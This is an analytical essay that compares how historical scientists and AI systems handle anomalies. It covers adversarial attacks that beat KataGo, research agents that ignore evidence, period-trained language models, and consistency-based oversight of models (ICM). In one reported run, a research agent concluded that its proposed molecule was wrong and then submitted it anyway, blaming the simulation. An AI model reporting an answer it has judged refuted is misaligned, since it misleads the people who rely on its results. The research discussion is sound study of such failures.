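| May 2023 | Retrained loop attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Second retrained loop attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Second retrained loop attack | 4,096 | 3% |
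| May 2024 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 0% |
| May 2024 | Third retrained loop attack | 4,096 | 75% |

Between December 2023 and May 2024, Wu had added positions from the second loop attack and the gift attack to KataGo's training. Both attacks then almost stopped working, but the third loop attack, which formed a larger and more oblong loop, won most of its games. Even when KataGo used 65,536 visits, this attack won 56% of its games.

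The gift attack exploits a different mistake, described in *Beyond the Board* (2024). KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and then tries to capture a stone in return. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, which brings a group of the opponent's stones back to life. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network received a list of the moves the rule forbids.

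Tseng and colleagues tried a more thorough repair on the 2022 network. Over nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest opponent and then trained the opponent against the improved KataGo. The final version usually beat all the earlier opponents, but the last opponent still won 59% of its games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. A separate opponent, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train KataGo, won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The repair also seems to have made KataGo weaker in ordinary play, since the original 2022 network beat the repaired one in 66% of their games.

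Tseng and colleagues also tested whether the type of network caused the error. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board and might therefore evaluate large groups incorrectly. They trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. A retrained loop attack won 78% of its games against this program at 65,536 visits. They suggest self-play as a likely remaining cause. This is plausible, but they inferred it by elimination and did not train a comparable program without self-play.

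These results do not show how vulnerable KataGo is today, because Tseng and colleagues did not test the larger networks that its developers began releasing in May 2024. They thought that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. The main obstacle was the computing power needed to find the attacks, which in their nine rounds was 18 times the amount used to defend against them.

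### Were the repairs ad hoc?

The training on loop positions resembles Asaph Hall's change to the law of gravity. Hall fitted his law to Mercury's orbit, so the fit could not show whether the law held for other bodies. Wu's training stopped the known loop attacks, but that alone could not show whether the network had learned to judge loops in general. The network failed on new loops, which were an independent test. Human players find the various loops about equally easy to handle, because in each case they can capture the stones inside before losing the loop.

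But the repairs did more than explain the losses away. Wu added examples with different numbers of liberties to teach the network to tell safe loops from unsafe ones, and it did get better at some of them. New attacks also took more computation to train. The repairs didn't protect a core claim either, because training could change any part of the network.

The rule against early passing was closer to an ad hoc repair. It blocked one known mistake without correcting the network's faulty judgement, and it created a new weakness. In some positions, whichever player moves first in a certain area loses stones there, so both should pass. The version with the rule had to move, and it lost games the original would have won.

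Wu had earlier dealt with another weakness more successfully. In a ladder, one player chases a group diagonally across the board, and whether the group escapes may depend on a stone far away. Go programs often misjudge this, so he added a separate calculation of which groups a ladder can capture and gave the network the result. The calculation works for ladders nobody has seen before, but Wu could write it only because he already understood the problem.

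### Why the error could be proved

The result of the game showed that KataGo was wrong, so nobody needed a rival theory of Go. Once the opponent had captured the loop, the stones came off the board and the rules determined the winner. An expert could then review the game and find the last move at which KataGo could have saved those stones. The only auxiliary hypothesis available to KataGo's defenders was that the program was playing under unfamiliar rules. Wang and colleagues ruled this out by using rules on which it had trained.

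They could also play about a million games against a program that did not change, and every game gave a clear result. Chemists and astronomers could not test a theory in a million new situations and learn each time whether it had failed.

Even so, the exact rules helped only after someone had reached the right positions. Professionals and amateurs had used KataGo to play and analyse games since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the loops before their program did.

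## How AI research agents and period-trained language models treat contrary evidence

Scientific reasoners, human or artificial, seldom get evidence of a mistake as clear as a Go program gets when its stones are captured. They can ignore a result that contradicts their theory, explain it away by changing an auxiliary hypothesis, or revise the core claim. Chemists did all three with phlogiston. Most defenders left the weight of a calx out of their handbooks, Chardenon proposed that phlogiston was inherently light, and Kirwan finally abandoned the theory.

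An AI model has to mention a result to explain it away, so a reader can object, but a result that the model ignores may never appear in its reasoning.

### 25,000 runs by AI research agents

An agent is a language model that can use tools, read the results and choose its next step. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight areas of science. They used the models GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b.

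Some tasks, such as running a molecular simulation, followed a known procedure. In others the agent had to work out something hidden, such as which metal ions were in a solution, by adding reagents and watching for colours and precipitates, or how a network of resistors was connected, by taking measurements between pairs of points. The best agents were almost perfect on the more closely guided simulation tasks, but no agent reached 60% on the hardest ion problems or the hardest problems of working out a molecule's structure from its spectra.

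To see how the agents reached their answers, the researchers examined 626 records of runs in which the agent had written out its reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under test, did the labelling in two stages:

1. It marked each step as, for example, a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence or a judgement.
2. It drew links between the steps, such as from a result to the judgement it informed or the hypothesis it contradicted.

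A program then searched these diagrams for patterns. If no later step drew on a result, the result counted as ignored evidence.

By this measure, the agents ignored evidence in 68% of the records and revised a belief after a refutation in 26%. They used several independent tests to evaluate one hypothesis in only 7%. The table gives the rates for each model.

| Pattern found in the record | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
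|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never uses a result | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| A contradiction leads to no new hypothesis | 23% | 24% | 8% |
| The agent keeps its hypothesis and adjusts its tests | 13% | 17% | 4% |
| Contrary evidence leads to a new hypothesis | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Several independent tests bear on one hypothesis | 13% | 2% | 6% |

(The paper contradicts itself here. Its appendix also says that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o ignored evidence in 88% of records and revised beliefs after a refutation in only 4% and 1%.)

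The 68% figure is the share of records with at least one unused result, not the share of results that agents ignored. If an agent had a 5% chance of leaving each result unused, a run with 20 results would have a 64% chance of including at least one unused result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed best and also tended to use tools most often, which may partly explain its high rate.

Many of the unused results were probably not anomalies either. The labelling rules counted every tool output as evidence, even a list of files. Agents left results unused more often on procedural tasks (82% of records) than on tasks that required testing hypotheses (60%).

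The labels are also uncertain. Experts reviewed 25 of the records and agreed with about 96% of the model's labels. But evidence counts as ignored when a link is missing, and the researchers had instructed the model to leave out uncertain links. Experts who mainly check the links in a record can easily overlook wrongly omitted ones.

In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o mistook a folder for a file, and Ríos-García and colleagues write that it never revised this belief. But a later script in the same record uses a file inside that folder, so the agent had apparently corrected the mistake without noting the correction.

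Another example looks much more like a historical repair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trying to identify a molecule and proposed one with an isopropyl group. In its simulated spectrum, one signal came from six hydrogen atoms, but the corresponding signal in the measured spectrum came from three. The agent wrote that its proposal was therefore wrong. Shortly afterwards it submitted the same molecule as its final answer, reasoning that simulations are approximate.

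The agent had kept its hypothesis by blaming an auxiliary assumption, that the simulation was accurate. This was a poor choice, because an isopropyl group has six such hydrogen atoms no matter how rough the simulation is.

The published rates do not measure how often agents explain evidence away like this. When a contradiction leads to no new hypothesis, the agent may have made an excuse or simply moved on. Ríos-García and colleagues use the term "ad hoc rescue" for cases where an agent keeps its hypothesis and adjusts its tests, but they also list this pattern among the productive ones. Both descriptions can be right, since a faulty test needs adjusting. Even when an agent forms a new hypothesis, it may change only a detail and keep its main idea.

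If the labels are roughly correct, these agents failed to follow up a result far more often than they defended a hypothesis against a result they recognised as contrary. Rates for human chemists on the same tasks would help readers judge how bad this is.

### Making agents record their hypotheses

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better software around a model cannot fix these failures by itself, and that developers will probably have to change how they train the models. They compared only two simple kinds of software, which made little difference to the results. They also gave agents the opening steps of earlier successful runs. On tasks that required testing hypotheses, this helped only when the agents received almost the whole solution.

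Two later systems make the agent keep an explicit record of its hypotheses. Both teams tested their systems with GPT-5.5, which is newer than the three models above. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) introduced the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. The agent enters each hypothesis in a register with a probability that it is true, and can change that probability only by attaching evidence that passes a check. It may declare a hypothesis supported once the probability reaches 0.8, or refuted once it falls to 0.2.

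Agents were asked which crystal structures a computer model of atomic forces favours in a family of compounds, and why. Over three runs, a GPT-5.5 agent without the protocol spent 83% of its recorded steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. This is weak evidence that newer models ignore results, because the agent had no register for recording beliefs and could have revised one without producing a step that counted as an update.

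Agents with the protocol did abandon hypotheses. In one run, the agent assigned a probability of 0.50 to the hypothesis that a textbook electronic effect explains how atoms arrange themselves, and lowered it to 0.14 after testing. It then refined the hypothesis and gave the new version a probability of 0.58, which it lowered to 0.18.

But no hypothesis with a starting probability above 0.7 was refuted. Takahara and Mizoguchi point out that the agent may have given high probabilities only to hypotheses that deserved them, or may not have tested those hypotheses severely enough. The register is not enough to tell which explanation is right, because the agent chose both the starting probabilities and the tests.

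Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EvoSCM*, had the agent maintain several rival hypotheses at once. Each is a causal model, which specifies what affects what and by how much. The system repeats the following steps:

1. Find an experiment for which the rival models make clearly different predictions.
2. Record each model's prediction, then run the experiment.
3. Revise the models that failed, changing numbers and formulas first and adding or removing causes only if the evidence requires it.
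4. Discard any revision that conflicts with earlier results.

The preference for small changes resembles what astronomers did at Maragha, where al-Maghribī remeasured Ptolemy's parameters but kept the arrangement of circles. On its own, this preference could keep a false theory in use for a long time. EvoSCM counters this by keeping rival theories available and fixing predictions in advance, so a revision made to fit old data soon faces a test it could fail.

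Zhao and colleagues tested EvoSCM on problems that require the agent to discover unfamiliar physical laws by experiment. EvoSCM raised GPT-5.5's success rate on a single attempt from 7.3% to 56.4%, with about a quarter fewer rounds of experiments. The older GPT-5.4 improved from 1.9% to 38.1%.

These gains are evidence that the software around a model matters, at least for newer models and problems of this kind. They do not show that the models became better at noticing contrary evidence, because EvoSCM compares predictions with results in every round, whether or not the model would have done so unprompted.

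### GPT-1900 and the ether

Modern language models are trained on text that describes how the disputes over phlogiston, Vulcan and the ether ended, so their assessments of these theories reveal little about how they would have reasoned at the time. Some researchers therefore train models only on old text.

Michael Hla's GPT-1900, which has 3.3 billion parameters, is one of these. According to the model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, it first learned from 22 billion tokens of text written before 1900, then from further physics texts and examples of physics answers. In the last stage, it received descriptions of observations that the physics of its time could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. The model had to reason about why the old physics failed. A modern language model scored its answers, and training made high-scoring answers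 more likely.

Physicists in 1900 generally still believed that light was a wave in the ether. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts how Lorentz had reconciled this belief with the Michelson–Morley result by proposing that objects moving through the ether shrink just enough to hide its effect.

GPT-1900 partly succeeded in moving towards twentieth-century explanations, but one of its answers about gravity and light was that gravity pulls on the ether, the supposed medium that carries light. This answer keeps the core claim that light needs a medium and adds an auxiliary hypothesis about how gravity affects that medium. A physicist in 1900 might well have considered the same idea. But without a rule for how strongly gravity pulls on the ether, the idea would fit any amount of light bending, whereas general relativity predicted a specific amount.

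The successes are hard to interpret because the judge could draw on modern physics when scoring answers. If one answer in a thousand happened to suggest that light comes in separate packets of energy, the judge would score it highly on that basis. Training would then make that answer common, even if nothing in the model's own reasoning favoured it. The training also effectively supplied the conclusion that the old physics was wrong, which the physicists of 1900 had to reach for themselves.

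The version on the card scored 0.58 on the physics evaluation, but Hla saved it at the point in training where that score was highest, which tends to overstate how good a model is. A later version did better.

GPT-1900's failures are ambiguous too. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) gave several period-trained models a multiple-choice test of school science. Before its training on physics, GPT-1900 got 23.9% of the harder questions right, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The questions' modern wording may have lowered its score, but a model this weak might repeat the ether theory from its training text without weighing any evidence.

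### Keeping later knowledge out

A larger model would be a better test, but training one requires more old text, which often contains later additions. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* gives the example of a book from 1925 with a preface from a 1960 edition. The article is about talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1931 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). Talkie got 35.6% of the harder science questions right, but Luo and colleagues report that it could also name the American president of 1936.

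Luo and colleagues were more careful about this with their own model, TypewriterLM, which has 7.2 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. When they taught it to answer questions, they took each training answer from a passage written before the cutoff and allowed only words from that passage and a short list of common words. They still do not claim to have removed all later knowledge. TypewriterLM, the more strictly controlled of the two models, was also weaker at science, getting 27.9% of the harder questions right.

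### The Einstein test

At an AI summit in New Delhi, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested giving a model all human knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it discovers general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915 (El País, *El test de Einstein*, 2026). *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general test of whether an AI system can independently rediscover known scientific breakthroughs.

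A 1911 cutoff makes the task easier than it may sound. By then Einstein already had special relativity, the guiding principle of general relativity and a first value for the bending of starlight. A model with access to all of this would start close to where Einstein was. GPT-1900 had no access to this work because its cutoff was earlier.

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) doubts that language models could invent the assumptions behind general relativity, though he accepts that one could probably derive the theory if given them. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he argues that AI models learn by reducing errors, and Newton's theory made almost none. The one known anomaly was Mercury's orbit, and a system that only tried to remove the error would have proposed another planet, as Le Verrier did.

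Zahavy is right that Einstein did not begin with a failed prediction. But a system that only reduces errors would not have kept an extra planet as its explanation of Mercury's anomaly for long if it also had to fit the eclipse photographs taken by 1908, which showed no planet large enough. It might then have tried Hall's change to Newton's law, which removes the anomaly completely, but precise calculations of the Moon's motion, available from about 1903, would have counted against that too. With enough data, such a system could reject both repairs and still have no better theory.

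## What the cases share and what exposed each error

The table compares the historical theories and the AI systems, which differ so much that few statements hold for all of them. For the AI systems, which do not state theories, the second column gives the judgement that proved wrong.

| Case | Core claim | Main anomaly | Repair | How long the error lasted | What exposed it | Was a rival available? |
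|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ptolemaic astronomy | The Earth rests at the centre | Venus shows all phases | The planets circle the Sun, which circles the Earth | About 1,500 years | The telescope, Kepler's tables and Newton's laws | Yes, from 1543 |
| Phlogiston | Burning releases phlogiston | Metals gain weight when they become calces | Phlogiston is light, or the metal also absorbs something | Most of the eighteenth century | Experiments on gases and the composition of water | Yes, from the 1770s |
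| Caloric | Heat is a fluid that is never created or destroyed | Friction keeps producing heat | Friction releases caloric already in the metal | About 70 years | Joule's measurements and Clausius's theory | Only in outline before 1850 |
| Newtonian gravity | Newton's law holds exactly | Mercury's perihelion advances too fast | Vulcan, or dust near the Sun | 56 years after Le Verrier reported the anomaly | Eclipse photographs, then general relativity | Not until 1915 |
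| Orbit transformer | Forces that follow no single law | Its force formulas contradict one another | Changes to its inputs and memory | Until researchers tested it on forces | Fine-tuning on forces | Yes, Newton's law |
| KataGo | Certain loops of stones are safe | It loses the loops | Extra training on such positions | Unnoticed until 2022, partly corrected by 2024 | A trained opponent and the rules of Go | No, and nobody needed one |
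| Research agent (one run) | The molecule has an isopropyl group | A signal came from three hydrogen atoms instead of six | The simulation is only approximate | Until the end of the run | The measured spectrum | Yes, other structures |

The durations are rough because they depend on what counts as the error. Astronomers searched for Vulcan for about 50 years, but Newton's law was 228 years old when Einstein replaced it.

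### Seven responses to an anomaly

*The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition* (Chinn and Brewer, 1993) examines why science students so often keep their old beliefs when a lesson contradicts them. It concludes that students and scientists respond to anomalies in the same seven ways. The responses differ in whether a person accepts the data as valid, whether they can explain the data or why they reject them, and whether they change their theory. The last column of the table gives an episode for each response that has one.

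| Response | Accepts the data? | Has an explanation? | Changes the theory? | Episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the data | No | No | No | Most defenders of phlogiston left the weight of a calx out of their handbooks |
| Reject the data | No | Yes | No | Bouvard blamed the old observations of Uranus |
| Exclude the data from the theory's subject | Undecided | No | No | No clear example |
| Hold the data in abeyance | Yes | Not yet | No | Einstein kept his 1913 theory although it gave Mercury too small an advance |
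| Reinterpret the data | Yes | Yes | No | Priestley took oxygen to be air without phlogiston |
| Change the periphery of the theory | Yes | Yes | Only an auxiliary hypothesis | Le Verrier proposed Vulcan |
| Change the theory | Yes | Yes | The core claim | Kirwan gave up phlogiston |

Excluding data means saying the theory was never meant to cover them. Chinn and Brewer's example is Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of tiny particles in a liquid. For nearly a century from 1828, researchers could not agree whether it belonged to biology, chemistry, electricity or the theory of heat, so specialists in any of these fields could treat it as outside their own.

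Chinn and Brewer give Mercury's orbit as an example of abeyance and write that no astronomer gave up Newton's theory over it. This is too simple, because Le Verrier added an auxiliary hypothesis and Hall changed the law itself. The classification works well for one person at one time, but people who share a theory can respond to the same anomaly in several ways.

It can also be hard to tell which response someone has made. A chemist who left the weight of a calx out of his handbook may have ignored the problem or hoped to solve it later. *An Empirical-Test of a Taxonomy of Responses to Anomalous Data in Science* (Chinn and Brewer, 1998) tested the classification and generally supported it, but added an eighth response, in which a person is unsure whether the data are valid.

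Scientists can repair a theory by rejecting data, reinterpreting them or changing the theory's peripheral assumptions. Rejecting an observation counts as a repair because, by Duhem's argument, the observation's reliability is itself an auxiliary hypothesis. These categories do not distinguish mistaken repairs from justified ones.

### Four possible warning signs

Growing complexity is one proposed sign of a failing theory. Phlogiston chemistry fits, since Cavendish ended up giving phlogiston four different roles, but Ptolemaic astronomy, the usual example, does not. Griffiths, who defends Kuhn in *Was There a Crisis Before the Copernican Revolution?*, replies that complexity need not mean more epicycles. Some astronomers used a different system made up entirely of spheres centred on the Earth, one version of which had 79 spheres. But Griffiths also says that astronomers revived this system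 only shortly before Copernicus died, long after Copernicus had first sketched his own theory. Griffiths also checked the history that Kuhn cited for growing complexity and found that it mostly describes failed attempts to improve on Ptolemy.

A second sign is a series of repairs that yield no novel predictions. Chardenon's claim that phlogiston is inherently light is a good example. The caloric theory is an exception because it made a successful novel prediction. In 1816 Laplace's formula and the measured speed of sound together implied that the ratio of air's two specific heats was about 1.43. Gay-Lussac and Welter later measured the ratio without using sound and got 1.37. The prediction may not have depended on the idea that heat is a fluid, but someone who simply counted successful predictions would have found it reassuring.

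Other false theories have had similar successes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* reproduces the philosopher Peter Vickers's list of twenty cases in which false hypotheses seem to have led to impressive results. One is Niels Bohr's prediction of the light that ionised helium gives off. This sign can also count against a true claim, such as the Copernicans' reply that the stars were too far away to shift visibly.

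Incompatible versions of a theory may also be a warning. Phlogiston chemists produced more and more of them, and researchers found a different formula for the orbit transformer's forces in each sample. But astronomers used a single law of gravity for more than two centuries, apart from a few proposals like Hall's. Even for phlogiston the warning came late, because the versions multiplied fastest from 1784, when Lavoisier's theory was nearly complete and chemists could learn more by comparing the two theories directly.

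The last sign, a coincidence the theory doesn't explain, did appear in the two theories that lasted longest. The Sun's motion appeared in all of Ptolemy's planetary models, though nothing in his theory required it. In Newton's theory, a body's mass determines both how strongly gravity pulls on it and how hard it is to accelerate, and Newton gave no reason for this. The Earth's motion explains the first coincidence, and general relativity explains the second. Phlogiston theory lacked this sign, and even removed a coincidence by explaining why charcoal, oil and fat can all restore a metal.

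Some coincidences need no deeper explanation. For example, the Sun and the Moon look almost the same size from the Earth, and astronomers accept this as chance. Kepler thought the number and spacing of the planets did need a deeper explanation, and he found one that was elegant but false. It is hard to know which coincidences matter before anyone has a rival theory.

### New measurements and rival theories

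Kuhn and Lakatos both held that scientists do not abandon a theory because of anomalies alone, but only when they have a better one. Chinn and Brewer list an available alternative as one of four things that affect how a person responds to an anomaly. The others are the person's existing beliefs, the data, and how the person evaluates the data.

In three of the historical cases, an important measurement came well before a successful rival theory. Guyton's demonstration that metals in general gain weight when heated in air came 13 years before the turning point in the dispute over phlogiston. Rumford published his cannon experiments 52 years before Clausius's theory of heat, and Le Verrier reported Mercury's unexplained advance 56 years before Einstein accounted for it. The order was reversed for Earth-centered astronomy, where Copernicus published his rival theory 67 years before Galileo saw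 the phases of Venus.

Scientists could reject a repair to a theory because of measurements, without having a rival theory. By 1908 eclipse photographs had ruled out a planet large enough to explain Mercury's motion, although nobody had a better theory of gravity. Astronomers still kept Newton's law, for a good reason: it accounted for about 531 of the 574 arcseconds by which Mercury's perihelion advances each century. Kuhn and Lakatos therefore seem to be right that scientists in these cases needed a rival before they gave up a theory's core claims, but this does not hold for the repairs that protected those claims.

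Of the two best-studied AI systems, KataGo could be proved wrong with the rules of Go alone, but testing the orbit transformer on forces required Newton's law.

New measurements and rival theories also depend on each other. Joule's measurements were evidence against caloric and gave supporters of the rival theory a number they had lacked. General relativity gave astronomers a reason to measure how much the Sun bends starlight.

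### Rivals that nobody has thought of

If scientists give up a core claim only when they have a rival, a false theory can survive for as long as nobody thinks of a better one. The philosopher Kyle Stanford calls these missing theories unconceived alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on underdetermination sets out his argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. In the past, scientists could often think of only one or a few theories that fitted their evidence well.
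2. Later scientists found very different theories that the same evidence would have supported just as well.
3. There are therefore probably alternatives to today's theories that nobody has thought of yet.

His examples include the succession from Aristotle's theory of motion to those of Descartes, Newton and modern physics. He requires only that the new theory fit the evidence scientists had at the time, not that it always make the same predictions as the old one.

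Other philosophers are unwilling to doubt a well-supported theory merely because an alternative might exist. Philip Kitcher asked sceptics to "give us a rival explanation", so that scientists could judge whether it was serious. That demand is sensible for someone who has to choose a theory today. But Le Verrier could have made it in 1859, when nobody could have met it, even though Newton's law was not exactly true.

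Some of the historical cases support Stanford better than others. Nobody had conceived of general relativity when astronomers began to look for Vulcan. But Jean Rey had proposed in 1630 that metals take up air, and Rumford thought that heat was motion. The Greek astronomer Aristarchus had put the Sun at the centre in the third century BC, and Gingerich sees no astronomical reason why someone could not have defended such a system centuries before Copernicus. In these cases the basic idea existed, but nobody had developed it far enough to compete with the accepted theory.

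The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on theory change adds that unconceived alternatives threaten our picture of the world only if they differ radically from present theories. The threat is therefore much smaller if scientists usually keep most of a theory when they replace it.

### Does past failure predict future failure?

In 1981 Laudan listed about a dozen successful but false theories, including phlogiston and caloric. He claimed that for every highly successful past theory whose central terms we still think refer to real things, one could find half a dozen whose terms do not. Many philosophers have read this as an argument, called the pessimistic induction, that today's successful theories are probably false too. Others think Laudan only wanted to show that success is not a reliable sign of truth.

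Psillos's reply, which came up in the case of caloric, is that scientists keep the parts of a theory that produced its successes. Vickers has made this test more precise by giving a claim no credit if it helped only by implying a weaker claim that would have been enough. For example, Laplace's claim that caloric stays in the air during a sound wave implies that no heat enters or leaves the air, and his formula for the speed of sound needs only that weaker claim.

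It is unclear where this weakening should stop, because the mathematics alone may be enough to derive the prediction. Structural realists accept this result. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré, an early structural realist, used Augustin-Jean Fresnel's equations for reflected light as his main example at the start of the twentieth century. Fresnel explained the equations by waves in the ether, and they survived in James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism with a quite different interpretation.

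Kyle Stanford objects that defenders of such views use present theories to decide both which parts of an old theory were true and which produced its success, so the two are almost bound to match. The encyclopedia entry on theory change uses the case of Mercury to answer him. Einstein did not need general relativity to know that Newton's law of attraction accounted for the 531 arcseconds. This answer works well for gravity but less well for Stahl's theory of phlogiston.

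The philosopher Peter Lewis offers a different reply, that Laudan's ratio may reflect how rare true theories have been. If 20 out of 1,000 theories are true and all 20 are successful, and 5% of the 980 false theories are also successful, then 49 of the 69 successful theories are false. Most successful theories are false in this example even though a true theory is 20 times as likely to succeed as a false one. With the same success rates, Laudan's ratio of six to one would arise if one theory in 121 were true.

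Lewis's reply shows that success could be a good test despite Laudan's list. But in the example, a successful theory has only a 29% chance of being true. To be more confident, we would need reason to think true theories are now more common or false ones succeed less often.

Ludwig Fahrbach offers such a reason. He estimates that the amount of scientific work has doubled every 15 to 20 years and that the theories on Laudan's list come from the first 5% of it. He adds that scientists have abandoned hardly any of their best theories in the last 50 to 80 years. Brad Wray replies that someone in 1890 or 1950 could have made the same argument. If scientific work doubles every 20 years, seven-eighths of it is always less than 60 years old.

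The encyclopedia entry answers Wray that scientists at different times are not equally justified in expecting their theories to last, since some theories have much better evidence than others. This seems right, but it means that a theory's age and the number of papers about it are weak evidence that it will last. Ruhmkorff (2014), in *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions*, also thinks that an argument about all of science undermines itself, because it relies on current science to show that earlier theories were false and then concludes that current science is probably false. He sees more promise in arguments about particular fields, such as medical research, where there is evidence about how often results are unreliable.

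### The selection problem

Laudan chose theories for his list because they were successful and false, so the list cannot show how common such theories are. In *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, Mizrahi (2016) tried to avoid this problem by sampling at random. He searched dictionaries of physics and chemistry and a reference work on the history of science, found 1,046 entries, and drew 40 of them. Scientists still accept 32 of the things these entries describe, have abandoned 3, and are debating 5.

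These figures are probably too optimistic. Modern dictionaries mostly include what scientists now use, and a physics dictionary from 1820 would have listed caloric as accepted. Many entries, such as "enzyme" and "polar lipid", are also not theories of the kind on Laudan's list.

The cases of phlogiston, caloric, Ptolemy and Vulcan have the same weakness as Laudan's list, because they are famous for having failed. They show that people can protect a false theory with repairs for a long time, but not how often a repaired theory is false. If scientists made such repairs for nine out of ten false theories and nine out of ten true ones, finding a repair would not help us judge whether a theory was true.

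To judge repairs fairly, we also need anomalies that scientists were right to explain away. Chinn and Brewer mention a critic who said that Joseph Weber's claimed detection of gravitational waves could have come from pure noise, and later experiments did not confirm Weber's signals. They also describe geologists who dismissed the fit between the coasts of Africa and South America as chance, although the continents had moved apart. They quote the physicist Richard Muller, who says that a scientist who dismisses every claim of a great new discovery will be right 95% of the time. That figure is only an impression, and such a scientist would miss all the real discoveries.

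Researchers can measure mistakes of this kind when they know the right answer in advance. In a study that Chinn and Brewer describe, chemistry students got correct results that contradicted their beliefs, and 45% said the results were wrong. About half of those students gave a vague reason or none, but the rest named a specific fault in the experiment, which shows that people can name a possible error even when there is none.

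### The faster-than-light neutrinos of 2011

In September 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment reported an anomaly that seemed to contradict special relativity. They had timed neutrinos, very light particles that pass easily through rock, over the 730 kilometres from CERN, near Geneva, to a laboratory under a mountain in Italy. The neutrinos seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have, which would mean they had travelled faster than light by about one part in 40,000.

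Most physicists suspected a mistake, though they did not know what it was. They had some independent evidence from 1987, when detectors recorded neutrinos from an exploding star about 168,000 light years away a few hours before astronomers saw its light. If those neutrinos had been faster than light by the proportion OPERA reported, they would have arrived about four years early. A defender of the result could reply that only high-energy neutrinos travel faster than light, and that the neutrinos from the star had much less energy.

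Strevens's formula shows why it was reasonable to blame the experiment. Suppose a physicist gave special relativity a probability of 0.9999 and the accuracy of OPERA's timing 0.95. If the anomaly showed only that at least one of these was wrong, the probability of relativity would fall to 0.998, and that of accurate timing to about 0.002. But an astronomer in 1859 could have given the same probabilities to Newton's law and to there being no large unknown mass near the Sun, and would then have been almost certain that such a mass existed.

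In the autumn of 2011 the OPERA team repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses of neutrinos and got nearly the same result. This ruled out an error in how they had matched the neutrinos to the pulses, but the new measurement used the same timing system. In early 2012 the team found that a poorly connected fibre-optic cable had delayed a timing signal, making the neutrinos seem early. A second fault, in a clock, had partly hidden the effect. After the team corrected both faults, the difference from the speed of light disappeared, and other detectors in the same laboratory also found no sign that neutrinos travel faster than light.

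Physicists in 2011 and astronomers in 1859 both kept a well-tested theory and blamed something else for the anomaly. Neither group had a serious rival theory. Researchers could check the auxiliary hypothesis in each case without assuming that relativity or Newton's law was true, but the results differed. The OPERA team found a loose cable, while astronomers' photographs of the sky near the Sun showed no planet large enough to explain Mercury's motion.

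## What the cases suggest for overseeing AI models by consistency

The OPERA team could search its equipment for a fault, but people who oversee an AI model often have nothing comparable to inspect, because the model may be answering questions that no available judge can answer. In consistency-based oversight, they instead judge or train the model by whether its answers agree with one another.

People, the obvious alternative as judges, can also be consistent and wrong. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had five people read pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and say which the man had written. Their answers were perfectly consistent but correct for only 60% of the pairs, when guessing would give 50%. A language model trained on its own consistent answers got about 80%.

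### Training on labels that predict one another

The method behind this result is internal coherence maximization (ICM). It starts from a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training. Suppose the task is to mark solutions to school mathematics problems as right or wrong. ICM looks for the set of marks, or labels, with the highest score

U = α·P − I.

P measures how well the labels predict one another. It is the sum of the log probabilities the model gives to each label when shown all the other labelled examples. If the labels follow a pattern the model recognises, such as mathematical correctness, it can predict each one from the rest. I is the number of contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem both marked right. The constant α sets how much weight P has relative to I.

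Nobody could try every possible set of labels for thousands of examples, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds most likely given the others.
3. If two labels now contradict each other, try the combinations that don't and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if it raises U. Otherwise accept it only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.
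5. Repeat, sometimes returning to examples that already have labels.

Developers then train the model on the resulting labels. The table gives the accuracy of models trained in this way and of models trained on other labels. The last column is for an earlier method that relies on logical consistency alone. (It reads the model's internal activity instead of retraining the model, so the comparison is not exact.)

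| Task | Correct labels | Crowdsourced labels | ICM | Logical consistency alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking mathematics solutions | 78.1% | – | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Telling true claims from misconceptions | 92.0% | – | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | – | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Identifying the male author | 80.5% | – | 79.7% | – |

Most of the success seems to come from P. Without the count of contradictions, ICM did only moderately worse on the misconceptions, but on the replies it almost always gave every example the same label.

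Wen and colleagues also designed a task to defeat their method, ICM. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to pick the better poem. ICM did no better than guessing. It can find a pattern only if the model already treats it as a natural reading of the task.

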